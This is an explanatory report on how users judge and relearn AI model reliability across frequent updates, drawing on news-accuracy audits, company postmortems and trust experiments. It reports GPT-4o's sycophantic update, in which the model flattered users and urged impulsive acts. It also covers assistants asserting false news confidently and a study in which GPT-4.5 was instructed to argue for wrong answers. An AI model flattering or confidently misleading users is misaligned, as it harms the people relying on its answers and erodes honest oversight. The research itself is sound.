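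The routine works because a searcher finds out within seconds that a page is on the wrong subject and can then click the next link. Over thousands of searches, she gets a lot of practice at judging whether results are relevant. The routine still works when the engine changes, because she can read further down the list if the first links get worse.

She gets much less practice at judging whether relevant pages are true or whether the engine has left something out. In 2012, 73% of searchers told Pew that most or all of the information they found was accurate or trustworthy. But about four in ten had found conflicting results and couldn't work out which were correct, and about a third had discovered that really important information was missing. People who never resolved a conflict couldn't learn from it which source to trust next time. Others may never have seen the conflict. Fallows cites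 a study of college students who largely stopped at the first answer they found.

People also rarely compared search engines. In 2004, 44% of searchers regularly used only one. More recent evidence suggests that this still distorts their judgement. A field experiment described on ProMarket, a website about competition policy, found that Google gives better results than its rivals, but by less than users think. Inattention and default settings also help keep users on Google. A belief can stay stable for years because it is right or because people never try the alternative.

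### A summary above the links

Google now puts an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above the links for many searches. *An Eye Tracking Study* (Allawati, McKay and colleagues, 2026) recorded how 36 people in Melbourne used imitation Google pages with these summaries. On average, participants looked at the Overview for 27 seconds and at all the ordinary links combined for 15 seconds, although the links took up 2.7 times as much of the page. They still looked less at links lower on the page, much as in earlier studies.

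The first link received about 9% of viewing time in this study, compared with 31% in an earlier study of pages with only links, and 20% on pages with a single direct answer at the top. The studies used different people and pages, so the comparison is rough.

Looking at a summary for a long time doesn't prove that someone trusts it. Of the 33 people who gave written opinions, 15 trusted the ordinary results more, 12 trusted the Overview more, and 6 gave mixed or neutral answers. On usefulness, 15 preferred the Overview and 12 preferred the ordinary results. Eight people mentioned a need to check the summary. The participants were mostly young adults, all had university degrees, and the tasks avoided health and politics, where misplaced trust could do the most harm.

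People seemed to treat some questions differently. For tasks that needed only a simple fact, they spent 33 seconds on the Overview and 14 on the links. For tasks that required them to understand something, they spent 26 seconds on the Overview and 19 on the links, a difference that was not statistically significant. They may already have been learning when a summary is enough, although the researchers hadn't balanced the number of tasks of each kind.

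The experiment can't show how often people open an Overview's sources, because the researchers removed the source links to suit their eye-tracking equipment. There are reasons to expect people to check sources less than before. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) points out that an Overview may give people less incentive to visit the sites it draws on. Many people don't even finish the summary, according to a study that followed 70 people through eight search tasks, reported in PPC Land's *Most users only read top third of Google AI Overviews* (2025).

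The old search habit is poorly suited to these summaries. Years of use taught people that the first result was probably relevant, and they checked by opening it. An Overview can be relevant and still give a wrong date or dose. Its place on the page doesn't show whether it is accurate, so a person who reads no further may never discover the error.

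## What changes when a model is updated, and whether users notice

Search engines changed for years without forcing people to change how they searched, because anyone could see at once that a page was on the wrong subject. Users can't judge an AI model's answers as easily. An update can change how often the answers are right, which tasks the model gets wrong, how confident the answers sound and what people use the model for. Users can readily see only the change in tone, and the answers can sound more confident while becoming less accurate.

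### The pace of releases

By a rough count, OpenAI and Anthropic each launched six models to the public in 2025. In 2026, up to 5 December, OpenAI launched eight, about one every six weeks, and Anthropic launched ten, about one every five weeks. The count leaves out models that only selected organisations could use, models that anyone can download, and small variants that followed a main launch. Google's models are harder to count because it often launches several sizes at once, but its lighter model, Gemini Flash, went through four versions between May and early September 2026. Someone who always used the newest Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's main models, would have switched four times between February and September, after about eight weeks with each version.

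A model can also change without getting a new version name, as GPT-4o did. OpenAI introduced it in May 2024 and made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

People also use different versions at the same time, so two friends who disagree about how good a chatbot is may both be right about the one they use. When GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, only paying customers could use it, and free users got a smaller version twelve days later. Customers on one of the expensive plans could still choose the year-old GPT-4.5. One person's requests may also go to different models, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes some of them to a weaker model as a safety measure.

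### Are the answers getting better?

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 made 33% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.2, which it had released twelve weeks earlier. A user would have trouble noticing even an improvement this large. Suppose one answer in ten used to be wrong and now one in fifteen is. Someone who checks ten answers has a 35% chance of finding no errors with the old version and a 50% chance with the new one, so ten answers are too few for her to tell reliably which version is more accurate.

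The BBC has tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity twice, which gives an outside view of how they have changed. In December 2024 it asked them news questions and collected their answers, which its journalists then marked. It repeated the test in May and June 2025 as part of a larger project by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers 22 broadcasters in 18 countries.

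Between the two BBC rounds, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37%. The share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%, but that difference could be due to chance, since the BBC marked 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. The share that confused opinion with fact fell more, from 12% to 3%, as did the share that left out important context, from 22% to 13%.

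The assistants also improved at different things. The share of Gemini's answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25%, but the share with sourcing problems stayed at about 47%. Copilot's sourcing problems dropped from 27% to 10%, but it still left out context in about a quarter of its answers. ChatGPT and Perplexity showed no gain in accuracy. By mid-2025, someone who had learned Gemini's weaknesses the previous winter would have been too suspicious of its facts, though they would still have had good reason to distrust its citations.

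These comparisons are rough. The BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free ones in the second, so the results may understate how much those three improved. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o both times, which may be why its accuracy did not change. The broadcasters have an interest in the result, since they want regulators to act and AI companies to give their journalism more prominence. But their journalists are well placed to judge whether an answer misreports a story that their newsroom published.

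Across all 22 broadcasters, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem, and 20% had a significant accuracy problem. The assistants did worst on fast-moving stories. Leaving sourcing aside, EBU found significant problems in 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Sometimes the assistants had missed the news. In May 2025, Copilot named Francis as the current Pope and, in the same answer, gave the date of his death.

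When EBU (2025) published the report, it was looking for ways to continue the tests on a rolling basis, but it does not seem to have published a repeat in 2026. In July, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a news item about an EBU event in Geneva, still relied on the 45% figure. The answers behind that figure were more than a year old by then, and OpenAI had since launched at least six newer models.

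Capability has moved much faster on some tests. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, but leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes that figure from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), along with a score of 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

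A rise of 70 points in eight months can't be compared directly with six points of news accuracy in half a year, because the tests, models and dates all differ. GPT-6.2 may well answer news questions far better than GPT-4o did, but someone who hears about the puzzles can't tell how much better, and a guess based on the headline could be far off in either direction. The same model also gained 30 points on ARC-AGI-3 from a change in the software around it, and users rarely see that software.

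### Answers that sound surer

When a chatbot declines to answer, its user knows to look elsewhere, but chatbots now almost never decline. In the first BBC round, the assistants refused to answer 13 questions (12 of the refusals were Gemini's), and in the second they refused one. Across all the broadcasters' questions, the refusal rate was 0.5%. EBU also cites NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, which found that chatbots declined to answer 31% of its questions in August 2024 and none a year later. Over the same year, NewsGuard's measure of false information nearly doubled.

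So one test shows assistants improving over a period in which another shows them getting worse, and both results may be correct. Suppose that a chatbot declines 31 questions in 100 and gets a quarter of the rest wrong, giving about 17 wrong answers. If it starts to answer everything and still gets a quarter wrong, it gives 25. Its answers are as reliable as before, but users get more wrong ones and are no longer warned about hard questions by the chatbot declining to answer them.

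The assistants' tone adds to the difficulty. Several broadcasters complained that the assistants wrote like confident journalists whether or not they had the facts. After two NASA astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days, Gemini was asked in Finnish why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. It denied that this had happened and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations can similarly make people more confident in an answer without helping them tell whether it is right.

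### New jobs for the same system

People learn how a system behaves from the tasks they give it, and those tasks keep changing. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. The checks before release did not cover this use well, and a good record on recipes and spreadsheets was no evidence of how the system would respond to someone in distress.

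Companies also change what AI systems are used for, and now offer assistants that can send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. A user who doubts an answer can check it before relying on it, but she can't check an email before it goes out if the assistant has already sent it. She may know how often the system gets facts right and still have little idea how often it will send the wrong message to the wrong person. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents became more accurate without becoming much more consistent, which suggests that users will take longer to learn how often an assistant acts wrongly than how often it gets facts right.

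### Updates that made things worse

OpenAI and Anthropic have published unusually detailed accounts of updates and faults that made their products worse. The table shows when each problem began and when the company recognised and fixed it.

| Problem | Began | Recognised | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattered its users | 24 April 2025 | By 27 April | From 28 April, over about a day |
| Some Claude requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | Early September | 4 to 18 September |
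| Claude Code reasoned less by default | 4 March 2026 | Complaints began soon after | 7 April |
| Claude Code kept losing its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Cause found after more than a week | 10 April |
| Claude Code had to keep its replies short | 16 April 2026 | By 20 April | 20 April |

The GPT-4o update made the model sycophantic, meaning that its answers were aimed at pleasing users at the expense of honesty or good sense. Besides praising users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked useful alone. One rewarded the model during training for answers like those users had marked with a thumbs-up. People tend to approve of agreement, and the new reward probably weakened the effect of other rewards that had limited flattery.

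Before OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update, its standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. A few expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and went ahead. It didn't announce the update because it expected people to find the difference subtle. Three days after the launch, the problem was obvious. The rollback reached users at different times. According to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote on 29 April that all free users had the old version back while paying users were still waiting.

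Anthropic's faults in the summer of 2025 were much harder to spot than flattery, which is easy to recognise and turned up in conversations of every kind. The first, a routing fault introduced on 5 August, affected about 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4, according to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025). Two more faults followed later that month. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic sent far more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the routing fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

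Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, shows that the company began investigating in early September, about four weeks after the first fault appeared. It credits users' detailed reports with helping to find the causes. Anthropic's own tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The reports were also confusing. One fault put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, while another just made the answers worse. If a person's request went to a wrong server, their follow-up messages would probably go there too. Some users therefore got worse answers for a whole conversation while others saw nothing wrong, and each group had good reason to doubt the other's account.

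Much the same thing happened in 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three separate changes, none of which altered the underlying models. The first reduced how long Claude reasoned before acting, to cut delays. The second was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug repeated the clearing at every step, so Claude gradually lost track of why it had chosen its actions. The third told Claude to keep its final replies under 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing found no problem with this instruction, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one measure, and Anthropic withdrew it four days after releasing it.

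Users had been complaining about a decline since early March, but Anthropic at first found their reports hard to tell apart from the usual complaints. Fortune (2026) reported that some users said they felt "gaslit" by the company's response, and several cancelled their subscriptions. After Anthropic explained itself, one user wrote that they appreciated the explanation but didn't trust it to be complete. The users had been right about the decline, and the weeks they waited for confirmation seem to have damaged their trust in Anthropic more than the faults alone would have.

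These cases suggest that people notice a change in a model's manner within days and a patchy loss of quality within weeks. The true delays are probably longer, since companies can only report problems that somebody caught. Programmers are also better placed than most users to catch them, because faulty code often fails when they run it. A small drop in the accuracy of medical or legal answers might go unnoticed for as long as that version is in use.

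### Why a better model can give worse results

Even an update that raises accuracy can do harm. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI system predicts which patients will return to hospital. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, and she keeps trusting its predictions for them.

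To measure this risk, Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score. It is the share of the cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version gets right

A compatibility score of 1 means the update adds no new errors. Suppose the old version gets 80 of 100 cases right and the new one gets 85, but 10 of the original 80 now fail. Both versions are right on 70 cases, so compatibility is 70 ÷ 80, or 0.875. The new version's other 15 correct answers come from the 20 cases the old version got wrong.

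A user who knew exactly which cases the old version got right could accept its answer in those 80, do the other 20 herself, and make no mistakes. If she keeps the same habits after the update, she accepts 10 wrong answers and gains nothing from the 15 new successes, because she still does those cases by hand. The update therefore makes her results worse, even though it helps a user who always accepts the model's answer, whose errors fall from 20 to 15.

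Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with a game in which workers recruited online labelled 150 objects as defective or not, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. Marvin began with an accuracy of 80% and failed on a recognisable kind of object, such as blue squares. At that rate, someone who accepted every answer would break even, so workers could make money only by learning where Marvin failed.

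Halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For some workers, the update added no new errors, so Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares, and they did better than before. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it used to get right. Those workers did worse than if there had been no update, because they had to relearn which objects it got wrong. Their results eventually stabilized.

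The game's payments show how long an update like this might take to pay for itself. In the example above, the careful user would earn $3.20 per 100 cases with the old version. With the new version, she would earn $1.20 under her old habits and $3.40 once she had learned the new pattern perfectly. She loses $2 per 100 cases until she adjusts and gains 20 cents per 100 afterwards, so if she takes 100 cases to adjust, she needs another 1,000 to recover the loss. If the next incompatible update arrives before then, she would have been better off keeping the old version. This assumes a mistake costs four times as much as a success earns, and she would recover much sooner if mistakes cost little.

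The workers also had an easier task than most users. They saw the result of every decision immediately, and Marvin's mistakes followed a simple rule based on things they could see. Someone who asks a chatbot about tax law may learn only months later, if ever, that the answer was wrong, and the chatbot's mistakes may follow no pattern she could describe.

Bansal and colleagues tested the compatibility of ordinary updates by training simple models on 200 examples and then again on 5,000, to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. The second version was always more accurate overall, but the average compatibility score, which is the share of the first version's correct predictions that the second also got right, ranged from 0.76 down to 0.40. In the worst case, then, 60% of the first version's correct predictions had become wrong. These models were small and the increase in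 data was large, so the figures can't be applied to a modern chatbot. They do show that ordinary training doesn't protect what users have learned about a model, because it takes no account of what the previous version got right.

Developers could change that. Bansal and colleagues add a second penalty to the training, which applies only when the new version fails on a case that the old one got right. When developers gave this penalty a moderate weight, updates became noticeably more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but pushing compatibility higher began to sacrifice real improvements. An easier goal than preserving every correct answer is to preserve those in the cases where a particular user trusts the system. Such an update is safe for her because she checks the other answers anyway. But users trust the system on different things, and a company with hundreds of millions of them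 can't train a version for each.

### Can people tell whether an update helped?

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested this question with 280 people, using a computer game. Participants corrected the moves of an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. The program then proposed a new version of the agent that fitted their corrections. Most participants watched the old and new versions play side by side before choosing which to keep. The experimenters had told them outright that an update could make the agent worse.

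Some people saw both versions on the grid where they had given their corrections. When the new version was worse across a range of grids, only 42% of their choices were correct, which is worse than chance. Others saw a grid chosen to show the largest difference between the two versions, and 72.7% of their choices were correct. Both groups were about equally satisfied with what they saw, so they gave little sign of knowing whether the display had helped them.

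Solomon and colleagues attribute the poor result largely to people's habit of assuming that updates are improvements. That is a sensible first guess, since about 65% of the updates in one group did improve the agent overall. But the familiar grid may also have misled people. The program had picked the new version because it matched their corrections on that grid, so the new version could play well there and badly elsewhere. Many people test a new chatbot in a similar way, by trying a favourite question, and they may be misled for the same reason.

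The experiment differs from ordinary chatbot use in two ways that could push its results in opposite directions. Participants had helped to cause each update, which may have made them hopeful about it, and company releases don't give users that sense of involvement. Participants could also compare the two versions directly, whereas most chatbot users first see the new version after the old one has gone.

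Solomon and colleagues read earlier research as pointing in the same direction. They cite a study by Zhang and colleagues as showing that users often keep trusting a system after an update has made it perform worse. They also cite a study by Wang and Yin, which found that changing an AI's explanations affects how accurate and consistent people think it is. If so, a new release that explains itself more fluently could gain trust without becoming more accurate.

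### Does it help to announce a change?

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Such notices may help. Solomon and colleagues cite a study by Pareek and colleagues in which just telling people that a model had been updated helped repair their trust after failures. Users also learn from a notice that their experience comes from an earlier version, which they need to know before they can start correcting an outdated belief.

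But people often don't act on a change even when they know about it. When Anthropic lowered the amount of reasoning in Claude Code, it explained why in a message inside the program. As complaints came in, it added notices at startup and made the setting easier to find so users could restore the old behaviour, but most left the setting alone. Some may have been content with faster answers, but enough people objected that Anthropic reversed the decision after five weeks.

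A company can't announce a fault it hasn't found. Anthropic didn't know about the misrouted requests of August 2025 until users had been complaining for some time. With a new model every five or six weeks and smaller changes in between, users also soon start dismissing plain notices.

The contents of an update notice probably matter more than whether one is sent. A developer can run both versions on the same questions and list the kinds of task where the new one fails and the old one succeeded. This is harder for a chatbot than for Bansal and colleagues' prediction models, because a chatbot's answers vary between attempts and often need an expert to mark them, but even a partial list would be useful. The doctor in their example needs to know that the system has got worse on elderly patients. An announcement that its accuracy has risen to 98% would make her less likely to check its predictions.

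## How one user learns from checked answers

Few users will see a list of the tasks on which a new release does worse, so they have to learn this from checked answers, one at a time. How long that takes depends on how much each answer changes a user's belief, how many answers she checks, and how rare the system's mistakes are.

### A simple learning rule

Psychologists often describe this kind of learning with a rule that moves a belief part of the way towards each new result:

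new belief = old belief + a × (outcome − old belief)

The outcome is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The learning rate, a, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the belief moves. If a user thinks a chatbot is right 70% of the time and her learning rate is 0.05, a right answer raises her belief to 71.5% and a wrong one lowers it to 66.5%.

This simple model assumes that she is learning about one kind of task, that she immediately finds out whether each checked answer is right, and that right and wrong answers affect her equally. None of these assumptions holds for real people, but the model gives a rough idea of how fast people can learn from experience.

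Suppose a release raises the chatbot's reliability from 70% to 90%, so her belief is 20 points too low. On average, each checked answer multiplies the remaining gap by 1 − a, which here is 0.95. The gap is about 10 points after 14 checked answers and 2 points after 45. If she checks only one answer in ten, she has to ask 450 questions to reach the 2-point gap.

A higher learning rate would get her there sooner. At 0.2 she needs only 11 checked answers, but her belief also becomes less steady, because each lucky or unlucky answer moves it further even when the system hasn't changed. If reliability stays at p, the variance of her belief is about a × p(1 − p)/2. For a system that is always 90% reliable, her belief will typically be off by about 5 points at a learning rate of 0.05 and about 10 points at 0.2.

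### When reliability keeps moving

Reliability may also drift, for instance through small unannounced updates. Suppose it changes by d between one checked answer and the next. Each check closes a share a of the gap between the user's belief and the AI's actual reliability, while the drift reopens it by d. The gap stops growing when these two amounts are equal, so a × gap = d, and the gap settles at d/a.

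A low learning rate therefore makes the lag worse, and a high one makes the noise worse. Adding the two gives the average squared error:

squared error ≈ (d/a)² + a × p(1 − p)/2

The best learning rate is the one that makes this sum smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives a³ = 4d²/(p(1 − p)), and putting that rate back into the formula gives the smallest typical error:

best possible error ≈ √3 × (d × p(1 − p)/4)^(1/3)

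The error grows as the cube root of the drift. If reliability is near 90% and moves by one point per 100 checked answers, the best learning rate is about 0.008 and the typical error is 2.3 points. If reliability moves ten times faster, the best rate is about 0.035 and the typical error is 4.9 points, only about twice as large.

A user's error grows with the cube root of the drift per checked answer. Someone who checks one answer in ten faces ten times as much drift per check as someone who checks them all. Because of the cube root, a user has to check eight times as many answers to halve her error.

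She also has to know roughly how fast the system is changing, because the best learning rate depends on it. A rate of 0.008 suits a source that drifts slowly, as Wikipedia did, but can be much too slow for a chatbot. If a new release changes the chatbot's reliability by 20 points, a person learning at that rate needs about 300 checked answers to come within 2 points of the truth.

### Rare errors take longest

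It gets harder to learn how good a system is as the system improves. Suppose a user wants to be 95% confident that a chatbot is wrong less than 10% of the time. If it were wrong exactly 10% of the time, the chance of n right answers in a row would be 0.9ⁿ. That chance falls below 5% at n = 29, so she needs 29 checks without an error. One error raises the number of checks she needs to 46.

She needs 149 error-free checks to rule out an error rate of 2%, and 299 to rule out 1%. If a new model comes out every five or six weeks, she has to do seven to nine checks a day to reach 299 in time, all on the same kind of task, and hardly anyone will do that for tax questions.

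A drop from high accuracy is also easy to miss. If an update raises the error rate from 1% to 5%, there is about an even chance that the next 13 answers a user checks will all be right. Even a careful user may therefore not notice in time that mistakes have become five times as common.

### Learning when the truth arrives at once

People can learn quickly if they find out the truth about every answer. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people played 50 rounds of a game with an AI assistant. In each round, participants watched coloured dots move for one second. The AI then named one colour as more common and stated how confident it was. Participants judged whether it was right and learned the result immediately. Each colour had the same number of dots, so nobody could judge by looking. The AI was right half the time, so participants could beat chance only by learning what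 its stated confidence meant.

One group had an overconfident AI, which was usually wrong unless it claimed more than about 75% confidence. These participants judged its answers correctly 55% of the time in the first ten rounds and 87% in the last ten. The share of its wrong answers they accepted fell from 62% to 19%. People with an underconfident AI reached 88% accuracy, and those with a standard one 86%. Someone who knew exactly how the confidence scores worked could have scored 97%.

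For a fourth group, Li and Steyvers reversed the confidence scores, so the AI was more likely to be right when its confidence was low. In this group, 44% of people failed to learn, meaning they judged at most 60% of the last 20 rounds correctly. In each of the other groups, fewer than 15% failed.

An extended version of the simple learning rule fits these results. It assumes that people turn the AI's stated confidence into a belief of their own using two quantities:

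log odds that the answer is right = b + w × log odds of the stated confidence

Here b is how much a person trusts the AI in general, and w is how much weight she gives to its stated confidence. Both change each time she learns whether an answer was right. At the start, people typically thought the AI was about 65% reliable when it claimed 50% confidence. With the overconfident AI, b fell below zero and w rose, so people discounted its claims but paid more attention to differences in confidence. With the reversed AI, people had to learn a negative w, which means treating higher confidence as a sign of lower reliability. Those who managed this had a learning rate for w after wrong answers that was about 30 times as high as that of those who didn't.

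These results suggest that if a release makes a chatbot sound surer about everything, people could correct for it within about 50 checked answers. They would have much more trouble if a familiar sign of a good answer became a sign of a bad one. An update can cause a similar reversal by introducing mistakes on tasks where users had learned to trust the AI, as Bansal and colleagues showed in their experiment with defective objects.

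The game was also much easier than judging a chatbot. The AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, and participants saw that confidence displayed as a number. A chatbot's tone is a much weaker signal, and its answers on different subjects may need different corrections. The results therefore suggest how well people can learn under nearly ideal conditions.

### Experiments in which reliability changes

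The AI in that game stayed the same for all 50 rounds. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed three experiments in which reliability changed without warning. Students classified ships on a simulated surveillance display with advice from an automated system. After each ship, they saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the next piece of advice would be right. For some groups, the advice switched between 95% and 55% reliability every 40 ships. For others, it began at 90%, dropped to 70%, 50% or 30% for 40 ships, and then recovered.

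The students' estimates followed these changes but never fully caught up. The latest result also had a large effect, so one mistake could lower an estimate sharply.

Strickland and colleagues used the estimates of 240 students to compare seven models of learning and one of no learning. The best overall was a version of the simple rule that keeps two running estimates, one with a low learning rate and the other with a high rate. In this model, a person normally uses the slow estimate but switches to the fast one when the two differ enough, because a large difference suggests that something has changed. Across the groups, the average slow rate ranged from 0.01 to 0.04 and the average fast rate from 0.11 to 0.44.

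By the arithmetic above, a user learning at a slow rate of 0.03 needs 76 checked answers to close nine tenths of a gap, while one learning at a fast rate of 0.35 needs only six. But a user who always learned at the fast rate would typically misjudge a system with a steady accuracy of 90% by about 14 percentage points. Switching between the two rates lets people react to a large change while keeping their beliefs steadier the rest of the time. However, with typical values, one or two mistakes in a row are enough to trigger the switch, even if they are bad luck.

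Individual students varied widely around these averages. Very few were best described by a model that counts all past answers equally, which would suit a system that never changes. Many more seem not to have learned at all. Among students who saw reliability fall only from 90% to 70% and whose answers clearly favoured one model, the model with no learning fit best for 47%. A drop that large between releases would be serious, yet many of these students showed no sign of noticing it, even though they saw every correct answer.

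Another experiment found even less adjustment. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, asked 80 people to say whether an image had more orange or blue pixels, with advice from an automated assistant. Over six blocks of 50 images, the assistant's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for half of the participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the rest. Everyone saw the correct answer after each image and, after every ten, rated their agreement with the statement "I can trust the automated system".

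Neither group's ratings followed the assistant's reliability. People who started with a reliable assistant trusted it more than the other group did throughout, including at the end, when it was right only half the time. Slow learning can't explain this, because someone with a learning rate of 0.03 would have ended most blocks only about three points behind the assistant's actual reliability.

The wording of the question may explain part of the difference from the ship experiments. Students in those experiments estimated a probability, which they could compare with what they had just seen. A person can agree that she trusts a system without having a particular success rate in mind, and may repeat her earlier rating out of habit. The participants' own results rose and fell with the assistant's reliability, so they were still using its advice. Holland and Neyedli suggest that those who began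 with a reliable assistant became complacent and stopped watching it critically.

In the process-plant studies that Lee and See reviewed, early faults also kept trust low after the automation improved. Together, these experiments suggest that people often notice a sudden large change when they see every result, but may miss a small or gradual one. None of them followed chatbot users through a real release, when changes come weeks apart and users don't check most answers.

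### A few confident mistakes

An older experiment suggests that people don't forget a bad experience as quickly as the simple rule predicts. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, showed people 60 invented questions, each with an answer and a confidence score from a simulated AI. Participants decided whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision, and then saw the result. One group saw ten answers with sensible confidence scores, then five wrong answers given with high confidence, then 45 more with sensible scores. A control group saw sensible scores throughout.

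The five mistakes had a lasting effect. The group that saw them bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the control group. It also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, judging 78% correctly compared with 89%. After the mistakes it earned about 4 cents per question, while the control group earned 5.2.

The simple rule predicts a much faster recovery than the experiment found. Suppose a user with a learning rate of 0.05 correctly believes that the AI is right 70% of the time. Five errors in a row lower her belief to 54%, but after 45 ordinary answers it is back within 2 points of the truth. In the experiment, people's bets were still low at that point.

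In a second test, Dhuliawala and colleagues varied the number of confident mistakes the AI made. One mistake had no clear effect, and three had a smaller effect than five. After the fortieth question, people who had seen five mistakes judged the AI's answers correctly 90% of the time, compared with 92% for those who had seen none. But they were still more reluctant to act on their judgment, betting 5.3 cents when the others bet 6.8.

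Their mistrust also spread from one kind of question to another. When the AI made confident mistakes only on mathematics questions, people also bet less on its trivia answers, and vice versa, though their bets fell more on the kind of question it had got wrong. This is partly sensible, since a fault in one area can be a sign of faults in others. But it makes trust less specific to each task. A lawyer embarrassed by a case the AI invented may stop using it altogether, even though it would have improved her letters.

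Betting money may have made people more cautious than they would otherwise be, and betting less is not quite the same as trusting less. But the experiment also made it easier to regain trust than it is in ordinary life, because participants had to keep looking at answers and learning whether they were right. Someone who gives up on a chatbot, like the plant operators who switched to manual control, no longer sees results to learn from.

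Excessive trust doesn't automatically correct itself either. A person who trusts a system too much keeps using it, but she can learn from its mistakes only if she finds out about them.

### When nobody supplies the correct answer

Jones and colleagues directly tested what happens when people never find out whether an adviser was right. In four experiments, participants answered 30 difficult two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, then discussed five of them with an adviser and could change their answers. In the first three experiments, which used students, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for a particular answer. The first four conversations gave the adviser a good or bad record, and the fifth tested whether that record mattered.

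In the fifth conversation of the third experiment, the assistant always argued for the wrong answer to the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. With feedback, most people gave in to an assistant that had been right four times and resisted one that had been wrong four times. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no clear difference.

The result also shows how learning to trust an assistant can hurt someone when the system changes. The assistant had been right on every earlier question and then became wrong. Of the people who had correctly learned to trust it, 67% gave up a right answer, compared with 38% of those who had used an equally good assistant without feedback. A good record is useful while the system stays reliable, but it also makes people less alert to the first failures after an update.

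People resisted the assistant less when they were unsure of their own view. In the first two experiments, the last conversation was about a question the participant had little confidence on. Without feedback, the assistant persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 89% if it had always been wrong. With feedback, it persuaded 95% and 61%, respectively. Learning that the assistant had been wrong four times in a row made people warier, but most still followed it.

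Trust in the assistant was high from the start. In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and a broader group of American adults, everyone received feedback. When the AI disagreed with people in their first conversation, it changed their minds 83% of the time, compared with 50% for human advisers. The AI's rate was only slightly higher, at 90%, after four right answers, but it was 55% after a mixed record. People seem to rely heavily on the AI at first and need evidence of mistakes before they rely on it less. Steyvers and colleagues similarly found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models.

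*The Role of AI Quality Disclosure in Lie Detection* (2024) describes an experiment in which people who didn't know how accurate their AI adviser was relied about equally on good, middling and poor advisers. Telling people the accuracy made them rely less on the two weaker advisers but didn't change how much they relied on the best one.

People seem to need feedback even though they can sometimes tell when an answer is wrong. In the first four conversations without feedback in the third experiment, the assistant persuaded participants of 81% of the true answers they had disagreed with, but only 48% of the false ones. Yet participants who had resisted false answers were no more careful in the fifth conversation. They seem to have treated each case as a disagreement about one question and drawn no conclusion about the assistant.

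Participants had some reason for this. Of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong, so their own certainty was a poor way to judge the assistant's answers. The questions were unusually tricky, but people also tend to ask chatbots about things they know little about.

Some people learned that an assistant performed poorly and still followed it. After four wrong answers with feedback, participants in the first experiment rated their likelihood of following the assistant's advice in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7, yet it had just persuaded 61% of them. Their trust had fallen much more than their reliance, perhaps because people who doubt their own answer find it hard to argue with a fluent explanation.

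Unlike ordinary chatbots, these assistants had instructions to mislead people and could invent facts to do it. People may detect a chatbot's errors more often when it has no such instructions. Participants earned nothing for right answers, and their five short conversations gave them much less experience than a regular user has. Jones and colleagues note that participants got either completely authoritative feedback or none, while most people get something in between.

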